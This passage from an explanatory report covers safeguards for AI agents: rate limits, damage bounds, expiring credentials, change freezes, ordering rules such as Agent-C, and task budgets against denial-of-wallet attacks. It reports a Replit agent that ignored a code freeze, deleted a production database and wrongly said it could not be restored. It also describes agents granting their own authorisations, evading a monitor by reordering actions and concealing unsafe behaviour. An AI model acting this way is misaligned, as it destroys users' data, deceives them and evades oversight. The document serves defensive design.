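A gateway also needs a rule for which actions count towards the same limit. On an ordinary website, atharva notes, a limit per network address makes everyone in an office share one allowance, while a limit per user gives each person their own. For agents, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which describes a security architecture for agents on servers, recommends limits per agent, tool and session. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for gateways, calls for limits per credential and network address. It also recommends quotas per tool and per tenant, meaning a customer organisation that shares the application with others. Limits per credential restrict what a thief can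 do with a stolen credential.

A limit per tool lets the developer allow hundreds of searches an hour but only ten refunds. The refund limit fails if another tool has the same effect, for example by issuing store credit. A limit per task soon stops an agent that gets stuck in a loop, but the allowance resets with each new task. If every incoming complaint starts a task, an attacker can reset the allowance by sending another complaint.

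A per-user limit covers all of a user's tasks, but an attacker with twenty accounts gets twenty allowances. A per-agent limit covers all of the agent's users and tasks, provided that all copies of the agent share one counter. An organisation-wide limit caps the total number of actions, but one runaway agent can use up the whole allowance and stop everyone else's work.

A gateway can combine several of these limits and allow an action only if it stays within all of them. It must then check and update all the counters in one step, as with a single counter. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls it an open problem to coordinate limits across agents, tools and tasks without making them too brittle or blocking useful work.

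The developer must also choose what the limit counts. If the gateway counts calls to the mail tool, one message to 500 recipients uses as much of the allowance as a message to one person. The gateway could instead require one permit per recipient. Similarly, Wroclawski's standard counts bytes instead of packets, so a large packet uses more of the allowance than a small one.

A cap on model tokens cannot replace limits on tool calls, because the model uses tokens to write the request and read the result, but running the tool uses none. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a proposed defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, therefore sets separate limits on the number of tool calls, their duration and the size of their results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a limit on call depth, the length of a chain in which each agent calls the next, to stop agents from calling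 each other in an endless loop.

A gateway can count attempted or completed actions. In Zhu and colleagues' specification, the gateway checks the rate limit after identifying the caller but before checking what the caller may do. If it counts every request at that point, an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions uses up its allowance, which slows any search for gaps in the policy. But ten malformed requests could then block a valid refund. Separate counters solve this, with a generous limit on attempts and a stricter one on admitted refunds.

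### Limits that protect a provider's capacity

Companies that sell access to language models also set rate limits. They cap the requests and tokens that each customer can use per minute, so that no customer takes up too much computing capacity.

In *HIVEMIND*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe what happens when several agents share a rate limit. They ran eleven coding agents at once under one account. Three failed after connection errors, wasting about 135,000 model tokens, although the provider could have served all eleven one after another. The team then built HiveMind, a proxy (a program that passes on requests) that queues the agents' requests, tracks the provider's limits and retries failed calls.

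In tests with a simulated provider, 72 to 100 per cent of uncoordinated agents failed when competing for capacity, compared with 0 to 18 per cent of agents using HiveMind. Retrying mattered most, and with only a limit on simultaneous requests, about 82 per cent of agents still failed in a test modelled on the original incident.

These agents reached the provider's limit while doing legitimate work. An agent doing harmful work may never reach it, since a model can request the deletion of a customer's account in a single short call. The provider's limit therefore gives little protection to the people an agent's actions affect, such as customers, and the organisation that deploys the agent needs its own limits on actions.

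Limits that protect capacity and limits on actions such as refunds also call for different treatment of excess requests. Wroclawski's standard requires network equipment to try to forward traffic above the agreed rate if there are resources to spare. That makes sense for protecting capacity, but a limit on refunds has to hold even when the payment system is idle. HiveMind hides a provider's refusals from the agent and retries the call until it succeeds or the retries run out. If a developer put the same retry mechanism in front of a refund tool, it would delay wrong refunds above the limit instead of preventing them.

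Websites can also limit the agents that visit them. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, propose that sites stop blocking agents outright and apply rate limits to agents that state who they are and whom they represent. Such limits would mainly protect the site and would not stop an agent from misusing its user's account.

### How much damage a limit allows

A rate limit can put an upper bound on damage if there is also a limit on the harm each action can do. Let t be the detection time, which runs from the first harmful action until someone notices and stops the agent, and let h be the largest harm that one action can cause. The total damage cannot exceed the number of actions admitted during t, multiplied by h. For a token bucket, this gives:

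damage ≤ (b + rt) × h

For example, an agent may issue refunds of up to $50 each, limited by a token bucket that has a capacity of ten and refills at ten an hour. If an injected instruction makes it refund people who are owed nothing, and staff stop it after six hours, it can have issued at most 10 + 10 × 6 = 70 refunds, for a loss of at most $3,500. If the agent's authority expires before anyone notices, the time until expiry replaces the six hours in this calculation.

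The table shows how the bound changes when one setting changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Most refunds | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | $3,500 |
| Staff stop the agent after 1 hour | 20 | $1,000 |
| Staff stop the agent after 60 hours, for example after a weekend | 610 | $30,500 |
| Bucket capacity of 1 | 61 | $3,050 |
| Refill rate of 5 an hour | 40 | $2,000 |
| No cap on each refund | 70 | No bound |

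The bucket's capacity adds to the total only once, while the refill rate keeps adding to it until someone stops the agent, so over a weekend, starting with ten refunds rather than one hardly matters. The choice of algorithm also makes a modest difference. A sliding log would reduce the six-hour loss from $3,500 to $3,000, but stopping the agent after one hour instead of six saves $2,500.

Without the cap on each refund, the gateway would still admit no more than 70 refunds, but the first could be for $50,000. Allowing only one refund an hour would not help, because that refund could be just as large. The loss would then depend on some other limit, such as the account balance or a cap on the total value that a task may spend. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that rate limiting reduces the impact of a compromised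 agent but cannot prevent a high-impact action.

The formula also assumes that every refund passes through the same counter. Ten copies of the agent with separate counters could cause ten times the loss. The formula works best where harm comes in small, separate amounts, as with refunds. If an agent leaks a customer database, the first leak causes most of the harm, and nobody can put a meaningful figure on h.

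Rate limits can shorten the detection time. An agent that issues refunds as fast as it can will empty its bucket almost immediately, and the gateway will refuse the next request. If this refusal alerts someone who stops the agent within half an hour, the agent can issue at most 15 refunds, worth $750. An attacker who knows the settings can avoid triggering the alert by having the agent issue ten refunds at once and then one every six minutes, reaching 70 without a refusal.

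Legitimate demand determines how low the limit can be. If the agent issues up to eight proper refunds in a busy hour, a limit of three an hour would delay some of them. An agent that issues incorrect refunds at its normal pace stays within the limit, so staff have to find those errors another way, such as by checking a sample of refunds.

### Testing whether a gateway counts correctly

Aravind (2026) tested the rate limit in AgentWall, software that checks agents' actions on a developer's own computer. The limit was 30 commands in 60 seconds, and a script attempted 35 in a row. AgentWall allowed the first 30 and refused the last five. The log recorded the rate limit, not a policy rule, as the reason for the refusals, which would help anyone investigating an incident.

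This was one of 14 scripted tests, of which AgentWall passed 13. In the failed test, it refused a deletion it should have referred to the user. The script sent its requests straight to AgentWall, so the tests did not involve a language model.

The result shows that the software can apply a limit of 30 commands in a simple case. All four algorithms would produce the same result for a quick burst of requests after a quiet period, so the test doesn't show what happens at the boundary between two counting periods. With a fixed counting period, the same limit might allow 60 commands within a few seconds, 30 just before the boundary and 30 just after it. A more demanding test would send requests on both sides of a boundary, from several copies of an agent at once, and after a restart of the gateway.

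A gateway that passed all of these could still admit 30 harmful commands, because limiting the number of commands does not limit what each one can do, and a single command can delete a project. Aravind acknowledges that AgentWall's protection weakens if significant actions can bypass it and that the tool does not correct a model's poor judgement.

### After a refusal

Zhu and colleagues' specification requires that a refused request have no effect on other systems. The agent also needs an error message that identifies the kind of refusal, because the right response differs. The specification gives each kind its own code. After a rate-limit refusal, the agent's software should wait, for the time given in the message if there is one, and check for updates less often. After a policy refusal, it should inform the operator and not retry blindly, since waiting will not make a forbidden action permissible.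 A vague message such as "request failed" does not give the model enough information to choose between these responses.

If the message gives no waiting time, the software can wait longer after each failed attempt. HiveMind doubles the delay each time, up to a maximum, and adds a small random amount. With a starting delay of one second, it waits between one and two seconds before the first retry, two to three before the second and four to five before the third. The random amount prevents agents that failed together from all retrying at once.

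Retrying is riskier when the outcome of the first attempt is unclear. If the connection breaks after the agent has requested a refund, the payment may already have gone through. Zhu and colleagues address this by giving each intended action a unique key. When a second request arrives with the same key, the gateway returns the earlier result instead of paying again.

Repeated failures can also be a reason to stop. HiveMind includes a circuit breaker, which by default refuses all requests for ten seconds if at least half of the last 20 have failed. It then lets one test request through and returns to normal if it succeeds. An automatic restart suits an overloaded provider, which may recover by itself. It is less suitable for an agent that keeps trying to exceed its refund limit, because the injected instruction or faulty reasoning behind the requests will probably still be there ten seconds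 later. That agent should stay stopped until a person has reviewed its actions.

Developers cannot assume that a model will accept a refusal and wait. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) found that agents behaved unsafely in about 65 per cent of runs in which they met ordinary obstacles, such as missing files or rate limits, and did not tell the user about roughly half of this behaviour. An agent that cannot issue an eleventh refund might look for another tool that pays customers, which is another reason for complete mediation. Staff should rely on the gateway's log to find out what the agent tried, because the agent's own account may leave it out.

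Handing the request to a person gives the agent a legitimate way to continue. In Zhu and colleagues' specification, if a request to change data is authorised but the agent may not carry it out by itself, the request becomes a draft that an operator can approve or reject. A gateway could treat refunds above the limit the same way. The operator should see the ten earlier refunds along with the eleventh, since a $50 refund may look reasonable until the operator sees that it is the eleventh to the same bank account.

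## Time windows on an agent's authority

The allowance under a rate limit keeps renewing for as long as the agent has access. Developers can also use time to restrict the access itself. A credential can expire, so an agent authorised at 9:00 can do nothing after 9:15. A calendar window can allow changes only during maintenance hours, or forbid them during a freeze. An ordering rule can require one action before another, such as identifying a customer before opening their order.

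None of these controls replaces the others. An agent may have a valid credential during a freeze, or act at a permitted hour but in the wrong order. The gateway also needs different information for each control. It can read an expiry time from the credential and the date from a clock, but it needs a record of the agent's earlier actions to enforce their order.

### Credentials that expire

Suppose a refund agent needs about ten minutes every morning to work through a queue of claims. With a standing credential, it could pay customers at any time. A credential service can instead issue it a new credential at 9:00 that expires at 9:15. The credential names the agent, the task and the permitted actions. The service signs it, so nobody can change the expiry time without invalidating the signature.

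An agent must not be able to issue its own authorisations. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, found this fault in their simulated system for planning medical evacuations. One rule let the agent share a casualty's record only if the record's release had recently been authorised, but the agent also had the tool that grants authorisations. In a test, the rule accepted an authorisation that the agent had issued itself. The team then changed the software to record who issued each authorisation and to ignore any from the agent.

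When the refund agent uses its credential, the payment system checks the signature, the permitted actions and the expiry time. A standing credential would pass this check all day, while a single 15-minute grant passes it for only 1/96 of the day. The difference matters most when someone finds an old credential in a log file or a stolen backup, because a short-lived one will almost certainly have expired. But the risk does not fall 96-fold, because a thief who copies the credential while it is still valid can use it immediately.

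Expiry gives no protection against manipulation during those 15 minutes. An attacker can submit a refund claim containing injected text at midnight, and it stays in the queue until the agent reads it at 9:05 with a valid credential. The attacker doesn't need to know when the window opens. The payment system receives a properly signed request from the right agent at the right time, so the check passes.

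The window limits how long a manipulated agent can continue. The earlier token bucket allows ten refunds at once and ten more an hour, each up to $50. In 15 minutes the agent can issue at most 12 refunds, worth $600. In a full day it could issue 250, worth $12,500. A day is 96 times as long as 15 minutes, but the maximum loss is only about 21 times as large because the agent can empty a full bucket immediately in either case. If the injected text remains in the agent's stored memory, the $600 loss can recur every morning until someone notices.

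### Renewal, expiry and revocation

Some tasks take longer than the grant lasts, so the agent's software has to request another. In OAuth, an application can hold a second, longer-lived credential and exchange it for new short-lived ones without involving the user. If the software renews every 15 minutes for as long as the agent runs, the agent has access all day, and the 96-fold difference between a 15-minute grant and a 24-hour one disappears. Anyone who steals the renewal credential gets the same continuous access.

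Automatic renewal is still better than a standing credential, because a copied short-lived credential soon stops working and the operator can stop the agent by refusing the next renewal. To limit the agent's own access as well, the credential service should renew only for a reason it can check, such as unfinished claims in the queue, and should set a deadline that no renewal can extend. A developer might allow 15-minute grants up to a total of one hour, after which a person has to approve more time.

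The payment system checks a credential's expiry time against its own clock. If that clock is two minutes slow, a credential that should expire at 9:15 works until 9:17. If the credential also has a start time of 9:00, the payment system refuses it until 9:02, and the agent's first calls fail for no obvious reason. Developers can avoid such failures by accepting credentials for a minute or so on either side of the stated times, but this adds about two minutes to every grant, which hardly matters for a one-day grant but triples the length of a one-minute grant.

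Actions begun within a time window can continue or take effect after it closes. If a database checks the credential only when an operation starts, a data export that begins at 9:14 can run long after the credential expires at 9:15. Before its access expires, an agent could also schedule a payment for midnight, and the payment would still go out. To prevent this, the payment system would have to check the agent's access again when each scheduled payment falls due.

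Cutting off running work can do harm too. If the agent's authority ends after it pays a refund but before it records the payment in the order system, the next morning's run could pay the customer again. Stopping the agent from starting new claims a few minutes before expiry is safer, because it gives the agent time to finish the current one. The unique keys in Zhu and colleagues' specification would also prevent the second payment.

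Revocation ends a credential early, for instance when staff notice strange refunds at 9:04. If the payment system checks every request with the credential service, the revocation takes effect immediately, but an outage of that service stops all refunds. If the payment system checks only the signature and expiry time, it will keep accepting the revoked credential until 9:15. A short lifetime limits how long a revoked credential can still be used, here to eleven minutes. The agent's software should also revoke the credential when the task ends, because if the agent finishes at 9:08, an attacker could still use the credential for the remaining seven minutes.

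### Maintenance hours and change freezes

Organisations often schedule risky changes for quiet hours and forbid them during busy periods. Engineers call such a ban a change freeze, or a code freeze if it covers software. The ban applies to all agents at the same time, no matter when each received its credential.

A gateway can enforce a freeze by refusing every call that would change a protected system between two dates. It needs its own clock, because the model gets the date only from text in its context, and the policy has to state a time zone. In much of Europe, a maintenance window from 2:00 to 4:00 local time lasts one hour on the day clocks go forward in spring and three hours on the day they go back in autumn. Staff also need a way to make urgent repairs during a freeze, and the agent must not be able to invoke that exception.

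In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it, broke a freeze that existed only as text. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days building an app there when the agent deleted the production database, which contained the app's live data. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

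According to SaaStr, the freeze consisted of repeated instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and Replit's architecture could not enforce it. Fortune (2025) called the freeze a protective measure, which might suggest a setting in Replit's software. In a post of 20 July, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), Lemkin wrote that nobody could enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit. He added that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds after he posted this.

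The agent could delete live data because it had direct access to it. SaaStr had assumed that the development database was separate from the live one, but they were the same. In an announcement excerpted by the news aggregator PulseAugur, Replit later confirmed that its apps had until then used a single database for both.

It is less clear why the agent issued the command. In its messages, the agent attributed the deletion to panic after database queries came back empty, and SaaStr repeats this explanation. But a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be plausible but wrong. NDTV quoted a post in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a refund and an investigation into what had happened.

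The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. Lemkin wrote on 19 July that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, had worked. Fortune's report that he recovered the data "manually" is therefore misleading if it suggests that he had to reconstruct it. SaaStr describes the recovery as successful but does not give a count of restored records. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost data that he could still recover.

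Masad announced within days that Replit was separating development and production databases, improving rollback and building a planning-only mode. According to the release notes in Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025), the agent can now also consult Replit's documentation, and a new database screen makes it easier to tell the two databases apart. The planning mode appears in Replit's *September 5, 2025* (2025).

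Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy. When the agent changes the structure of the development database, for example by deleting a column, the change reaches the production database only when the user publishes a new version of the app. The publishing screen warns the user of changes that could remove data, and Replit applies them after the user approves.

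Separating the databases limits the agent's permissions whether or not anyone has declared a freeze, and it would have stopped the deletion in July. A 15-minute credential would not have helped if the agent had held one at the time, and a rate limit would have let the first command through.

SaaStr doubts that the planning mode is a true code freeze, because it lets users discuss ideas safely but does not lock the code. Users can now keep the structure of the live database unchanged by not publishing. But a published app writes to that database, so a faulty app written by the agent could still damage its data. The restriction on the agent also covers only the database that Replit manages, and Replit's documentation describes apps that connect to a database outside Replit.

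### Rules of order

Some actions are acceptable only after another action has taken place. A shop's agent should identify a customer before it opens an order, and get confirmation before it charges a card. A gateway that checks each call separately cannot enforce these rules, because a forbidden call may look exactly like a permitted one.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces such constraints on an agent's tool calls. Agent-C keeps a trace of every tool call so far, with its inputs, its result and relevant facts from the shop's records. Developers write rules in a small formal language. *Before* requires an earlier call, *After* requires a later one, and *Seq* requires two calls in a given order. *Forall* sets a condition for every call to a tool, and *Exists* requires at least one call that meets a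 condition.

Take a *Before* rule in which tool P needs an earlier call to tool Q. If A is the condition under which the rule applies and B is what the earlier call must satisfy, the rule means:

∀t: (call(t) = P and A) ⇒ ∃s < t: (call(s) = Q and B)

Whenever the agent calls P at step t and A holds, it must have called Q at an earlier step s in a way that satisfies B.

In Kamath and colleagues' example, P opens an order and Q looks up a customer by email address. The rule applies to all orders, so A is always true. B has three parts: the lookup found a customer, the order exists, and that customer owns it. In the test scenario, a customer named Sofia Li asks to return a digital camera. The table applies the rule to a possible sequence of calls. The first call comes from the example, and the rest are illustrations.

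| Step | Call the model proposes | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open Sofia Li's order | Refuse | The trace contains no lookup |
| 2 | Look up a mistyped email address | Allow | The rule does not restrict lookups |
| 3 | Open the order | Refuse | The only lookup found no customer |
| 4 | Look up the correct address | Allow | The rule does not restrict lookups |
| 5 | Open the order | Allow | The lookup found the order's owner |
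| 6 | Open another customer's order | Refuse | Sofia Li does not own it |

To decide whether to allow a call, Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas. It then runs a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Agent-C allows the call only if the solver finds that the trace can still continue without breaking a rule. At step 1 it cannot, because any later lookup would come after the call. Agent-C also refuses the call if the solver exceeds its two-minute limit.

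*After* rules have a weaker guarantee. If a rule requires an agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C has to let it open a file, since the agent can still close it later. If the model then stops without closing the file, Agent-C can end the run with an error but cannot make the model produce the missing call. Developers should therefore turn requirements into prerequisites where they can, for example by requiring a backup before a deletion rather than after it.

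After a refusal, Agent-C makes the model try again. If the model's weights are public, Agent-C can discard only the offending part of the output and generate a different continuation. Companies that sell access to closed models do not expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to resubmit the whole input. In tests with the small model Qwen3-8B, resubmitting the input reduced the share of successful retail tasks from 42.1 to 36.5 per cent but enforced the rules just as strictly.

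### Agent-C's test results

Kamath and colleagues tested five models on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which another language model acts as the customer. They used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks and repeated the experiments three times. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed every rule, and utility is the share in which it also completed the task. With Agent-C, all models had 100 per cent conformance, so the table gives conformance only for runs without it.

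| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C (%) | Utility without (%) | Utility with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 23.5 | 11.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, retail | 31.4 | 17.5 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 34.7 | 12.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, airline | 30.7 | 14.7 | 35.2 |
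| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 | 17.3 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 |

The perfect conformance is unsurprising, since Agent-C refuses any call that would break a rule. The more informative result is that enforcement did not lower any model's utility. Part of the gain in utility comes from the scoring, which gives no credit to an agent that completes a task but breaks a rule. The smaller models had the most to gain because they broke rules in most tasks. Even with Agent-C, every model failed more than half of the airline tasks.

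The rules mattered more when the simulated customer was hostile. In 17 additional retail tasks, the customer tried to make the agent do something forbidden, such as sending a refund to an account other than the one that had paid. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4 per cent of runs and GPT-5 in 3.9 per cent, even though the prompt included the policy. With Agent-C, neither did so in any run. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may break fewer rules without Agent-C, but its guarantee does not depend on the model.

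Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with two other safeguards on the Qwen models. AgentSpec applies rules to individual actions, and DynaGuard uses a second language model as a judge. With Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, conformance was 84.1 per cent with AgentSpec and 77.1 per cent with DynaGuard. On airline tasks with the same model, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C, at 38.7 per cent to 35.8. An ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without any safeguard.

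The guarantee covers the formal rule, which may differ from what the shop intended. The refund policy requires the original payment method or a gift card already in the customer's account, but the printed rule accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name. Unless the refund tool checks who owns the card, the rule is looser than the policy. The rule for opening orders has a similar gap, because anyone who knows Sofia Li's email address can pass the lookup.

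Confirmation is harder to enforce than identification. For actions that need the customer's approval, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool that records the approval in the trace. A rule can require the agent to call this tool before a payment, but the model could call it when the customer had not agreed. The guarantee would be stronger if the customer pressed a button and the shop's software recorded it. Agent-C also assumes that nothing else changes the shop's records while it checks a call, which may not be true of a busy shop with several agents.

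### Order and elapsed time together

Agent-C's rules cover the order of calls but have no built-in way to measure the time between them. If Sofia Li identified herself at 9:00 and the session stayed open, the rule would still be satisfied at 17:00, when someone else might be using her computer. Kekatos and colleagues check both order and elapsed time using runtime verification, which compares a system's events with formal rules while the system runs.

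In a simulated medical-evacuation scenario, an agent may request a flight only if the flight received clearance and launch authority within the past six hours. For an urgent casualty, the injury report must also be less than an hour old, which sets a deadline for the launch. An authorisation to share a medical record lasts twelve hours and covers one casualty and one recipient. These windows limit the agent's authority as an expiring credential would, but the monitor calculates them from the record of events. Their lengths are adjustable simulation settings, not established medical or military standards.

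The team's own monitor had found violations at six points in 18 scripted sequences of calls. The team then ran the rules on the same sequences with two existing monitoring programs. MonPoly, which supports time windows, found the same six violations. DejaVu, which received a version of the rules without time windows, found five. It missed a launch that had every clearance but came more than an hour after the report of an urgent casualty. The agreement with MonPoly shows that the team's monitor applied the timing rules as written. Because the team designed the violations, the comparison does not show how many real faults the rules would catch.

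One tool call can have several effects, such as creating a record and opening a channel to another organisation. If the software logs these effects as successive moments instead of one, a monitor that advances its clock with each entry will measure the time windows incorrectly without raising an error.

Timing rules also catch only some kinds of harm. Alone, they stopped two of the scenario's nine attacks. Most of the others depended on where an aircraft or a record could go, or on what a document contained, so the team also needed checks on location and content. The combination stopped all nine when the monitor also refused calls that were only presumed to break a rule. Checking took about five microseconds per event on average, excluding the language model's running time.

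An agent could get around an early version of these checks by changing the order of its actions. The monitor blocked the agent from opening a channel to an unauthorised partner if a protected medical record could reach that partner. But the agent could open the channel before any such record existed and then create one. This worked because the tool for creating records bypassed the check, as did the tools for copying and summarising them. The team then wrote a test that uses every tool capable of placing a record somewhere forbidden and requires a refusal each time.

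Kekatos and colleagues measured the effect of enforcement with a simple scripted planner that did not know the rules. Over 400 simulated missions, the planner broke a rule in 77 per cent without the monitor and in none with it. With the monitor, it delivered the medical record in 85 per cent of missions, down from 100 per cent, because in the rest it could not reach a permitted destination. In a smaller test with the language model Llama 3.2 3B and injected instructions, the agent reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the monitor and in none of 12 with it. Even without injected instructions, the monitor blocked an average of 4.6 calls per run, and the model had to find another way each time.

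## Budgets for a whole task

A rate limit caps how fast an agent acts, but an agent that runs for long enough can still do a great deal. Ye and Tan retell how an engineering team's research system ran up a $47,000 bill for model use in late 2025. Two of its four agents kept asking each other for clarification, and nobody noticed for eleven days. If the spending was steady, it came to about $178 an hour, so a rate limit of $200 an hour would never have blocked a call. A $500 budget for the whole task would have stopped the agents in under three hours.

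A budget caps the total that one task may use and does not renew over time. A token bucket admits up to b + rt actions, where t is the time until someone notices a problem, so the limit grows as detection takes longer. A budget of B actions keeps the total at or below B, whether detection takes an hour or a month.

If a legitimate task needs more than the limit allows, a rate limit only delays it, but a budget stops it. A budget also resets with each new task, as a per-task rate limit does, so the deployer still needs a limit on new tasks or a total for the whole organisation.

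### What a budget can count

| Budget on | What it stops | What can go wrong within it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, or rounds of the agent's loop | A model that keeps trying without progress | Each step can be long and expensive |
| Tool calls | Endless searches or messages | One call can delete a database |
| Running time | An agent left on overnight | A fast agent can do a lot in a minute |
| Model tokens | Growing inputs and very long answers | Paid tools can add charges of their own |
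| Money spent on the model | The same, and needless use of an expensive model | Harmful actions can cost very little to request |
| Value moved by the agent's actions | Small payments that add up to a large one | Some harm has no price, such as leaked data |

Each budget leaves a gap that another can fill, so a deployer will usually want several. In Ye and Tan's scheme, the task ends when any one budget runs out. The framework in *Bounded Autonomy* allows each run 100 steps, 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes, and also sets a budget of model tokens. Ye and Tan report that eight widely used agent frameworks all offered limits on rounds and running time, but none offered a budget in money.

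When several agents share a task, they also have to share its budget. Otherwise, an agent could escape its limit by creating helpers with budgets of their own. Ye and Tan require the helpers' budgets to add up to no more than the parent's, and none of their 50 trials with a team of three agents broke this rule. They also suggest holding back 10 to 15 per cent for coordination and unexpected needs, and returning whatever a helper leaves unused to a common pool.

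Ye and Tan also measured how limits affect ordinary work. One agent wrote code for 70 programming problems while another reviewed it. The pair used an average of 3,461 model tokens per problem with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, and 34,606 with no token budget and up to six rounds. The agents solved 52.9 per cent of the problems with the tighter limits and 60.0 per cent with the looser ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

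The token budget probably explains little of this saving, since the average run used only 7 per cent of it. The agents with limits also had fewer rounds, and their prompts showed how much of the budget was left. The experiment cannot separate these effects, but it suggests that a generous budget matters mainly for the rare run that uses far more tokens than normal.

### How an attacker inflates the bill

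OWASP's category "unbounded consumption" covers applications that fail to control how much computation they use, whether because of accidental loops or deliberate attacks. An attack that makes a victim pay for unwanted computing is called denial of wallet, a term from cloud computing, where customers pay for each use.

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) study a form of this attack that exploits an agent's memory of its own task. A model needs earlier tool results to decide what to do next, so the host includes them in the input of each later model call, and the provider charges for them again each time.

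Suppose the first input contains P model tokens and every tool result adds T more. Over N model calls, the total input is:

N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

If P and T are both 1,000, ten calls use 55,000 input tokens and twenty use 210,000, so doubling the number of calls almost quadruples the bill for input. Input grows the same way in ordinary tasks, but an attacker can increase both T and N.

The attacker only needs to control what one approved tool returns. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an agent searches for a report, and the tool returns a long list of partial matches with a suggestion to continue on page 2. The result has the right format and looks relevant, so the agent continues. A filter for malicious instructions may not flag it.

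The team tested six versions of the attack. The simplest returns padded text and requests another call. Others vary the text, send the agent back and forth between tools, start with small results and enlarge them later, or adjust the size depending on whether the agent continues. One prompts the model to write long answers, because providers often charge more for output than for input.

Across 243 runs with six families of models, the total input reached as much as 14,293 times the size of the first input. That ratio makes the attack look more expensive than it was, because the runs began with a trigger of only two to ten tokens, so the costs at list prices are more informative. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, and 51 of the 69 attack sessions with a known price cost more than $0.10. The most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost $0.025.

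A loss of $3.40 is trivial for a company, but the attack can recur whenever an agent uses the tool. 10,000 sessions at the average of $0.82 would cost $8,200. A budget stops the cost from growing but can leave the task unfinished, so an attacker who only wants to disrupt a service may succeed by exhausting the budget.

Hosts can also make each later call cheaper by deleting or summarising earlier results. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping all earlier results, deleting them and replacing them with short factual summaries written by ordinary software rather than a model. On tasks where the history was mostly padding, keeping everything cost 21 to 36 per cent more than the alternatives. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded 2 times in 12 on each of two providers when those results were deleted, and 10 and 11 times when they were summarised.

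### Four limits before the next model call

Summaries reduce the cost of each call but do not limit how many calls the agent makes. Zhang and colleagues therefore add four limits, which the host checks before it sends anything back to the model. They tested three settings.

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Model tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
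| Growth of the input since the previous call | 5,000 model tokens, or 2 times the first input | 10,000, or 3 times | 50,000, or 10 times |
| Turns in a row with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Total cost | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The three rows on tool use together form one limit, and the two rows on model tokens form another. The comparison with the first input applies only if the input has grown by more than 2,000 model tokens, so that a task does not set off the alarm just because its opening request was very short.

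When the team replayed 41 recorded attacks, the limits stopped all of them under every setting. In a sample of six attacks, one of each kind, the moderate setting stopped each attack after it had cost between $0.008 and $0.128. Without the limit on growth, they cost between $0.100 and $0.151. That limit, which usually acted on the second or third turn, accounted for most of the saving.

A recorded attack cannot adapt to a defence, so the team also constructed sequences that kept input growth below the threshold. The other limits caught these at a cost of no more than $0.105. The limits stopped 23 of 25 live attack sessions, and the provider's own cap on request size stopped the other two. Zhang and colleagues have withheld their code and data for fear of misuse, so other teams cannot yet check the results.

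The limits had little effect on short legitimate tasks. The moderate limit on growth interrupted 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs. But the moderate limit on tool use stopped all 60 long test workflows, which had 8 to 12 steps, on the sixth turn because it allowed only five tool turns in a row.

The team then changed this limit to count consecutive turns only while the stored history was growing suspiciously. The revised limit interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the four limits together still stopped all 41 attacks. But the $0.10 cap now stopped seven of the workflows before they finished.

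To deal with that, Zhang and colleagues raised the spending limit as a task progressed. The agent started with a limit of $0.10, which rose to $0.13 after seven of ten milestones and to $0.16 after all ten, when the agent still had to deliver its answer. The host checked the milestones because a model or a malicious tool could falsely report progress. With the other three limits switched off, agents using the model Mistral Small 4 completed 22 of 24 long tasks on this schedule, compared with 13 of 24 under a fixed $0.10 limit. The average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113.

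The comparison did not include a fixed cap of $0.16, which might have let just as many tasks finish. Checking progress probably has the advantage of denying the extra money to an attack that produces no real progress, but this experiment included no attacks. The order of the runs also affected the results. Under the fixed cap, agents completed 4 of 12 tasks when they went first and 9 of 12 when they went second, possibly because the provider had stored parts of the input by then and charged less for them.

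### Reserving the cost before the call

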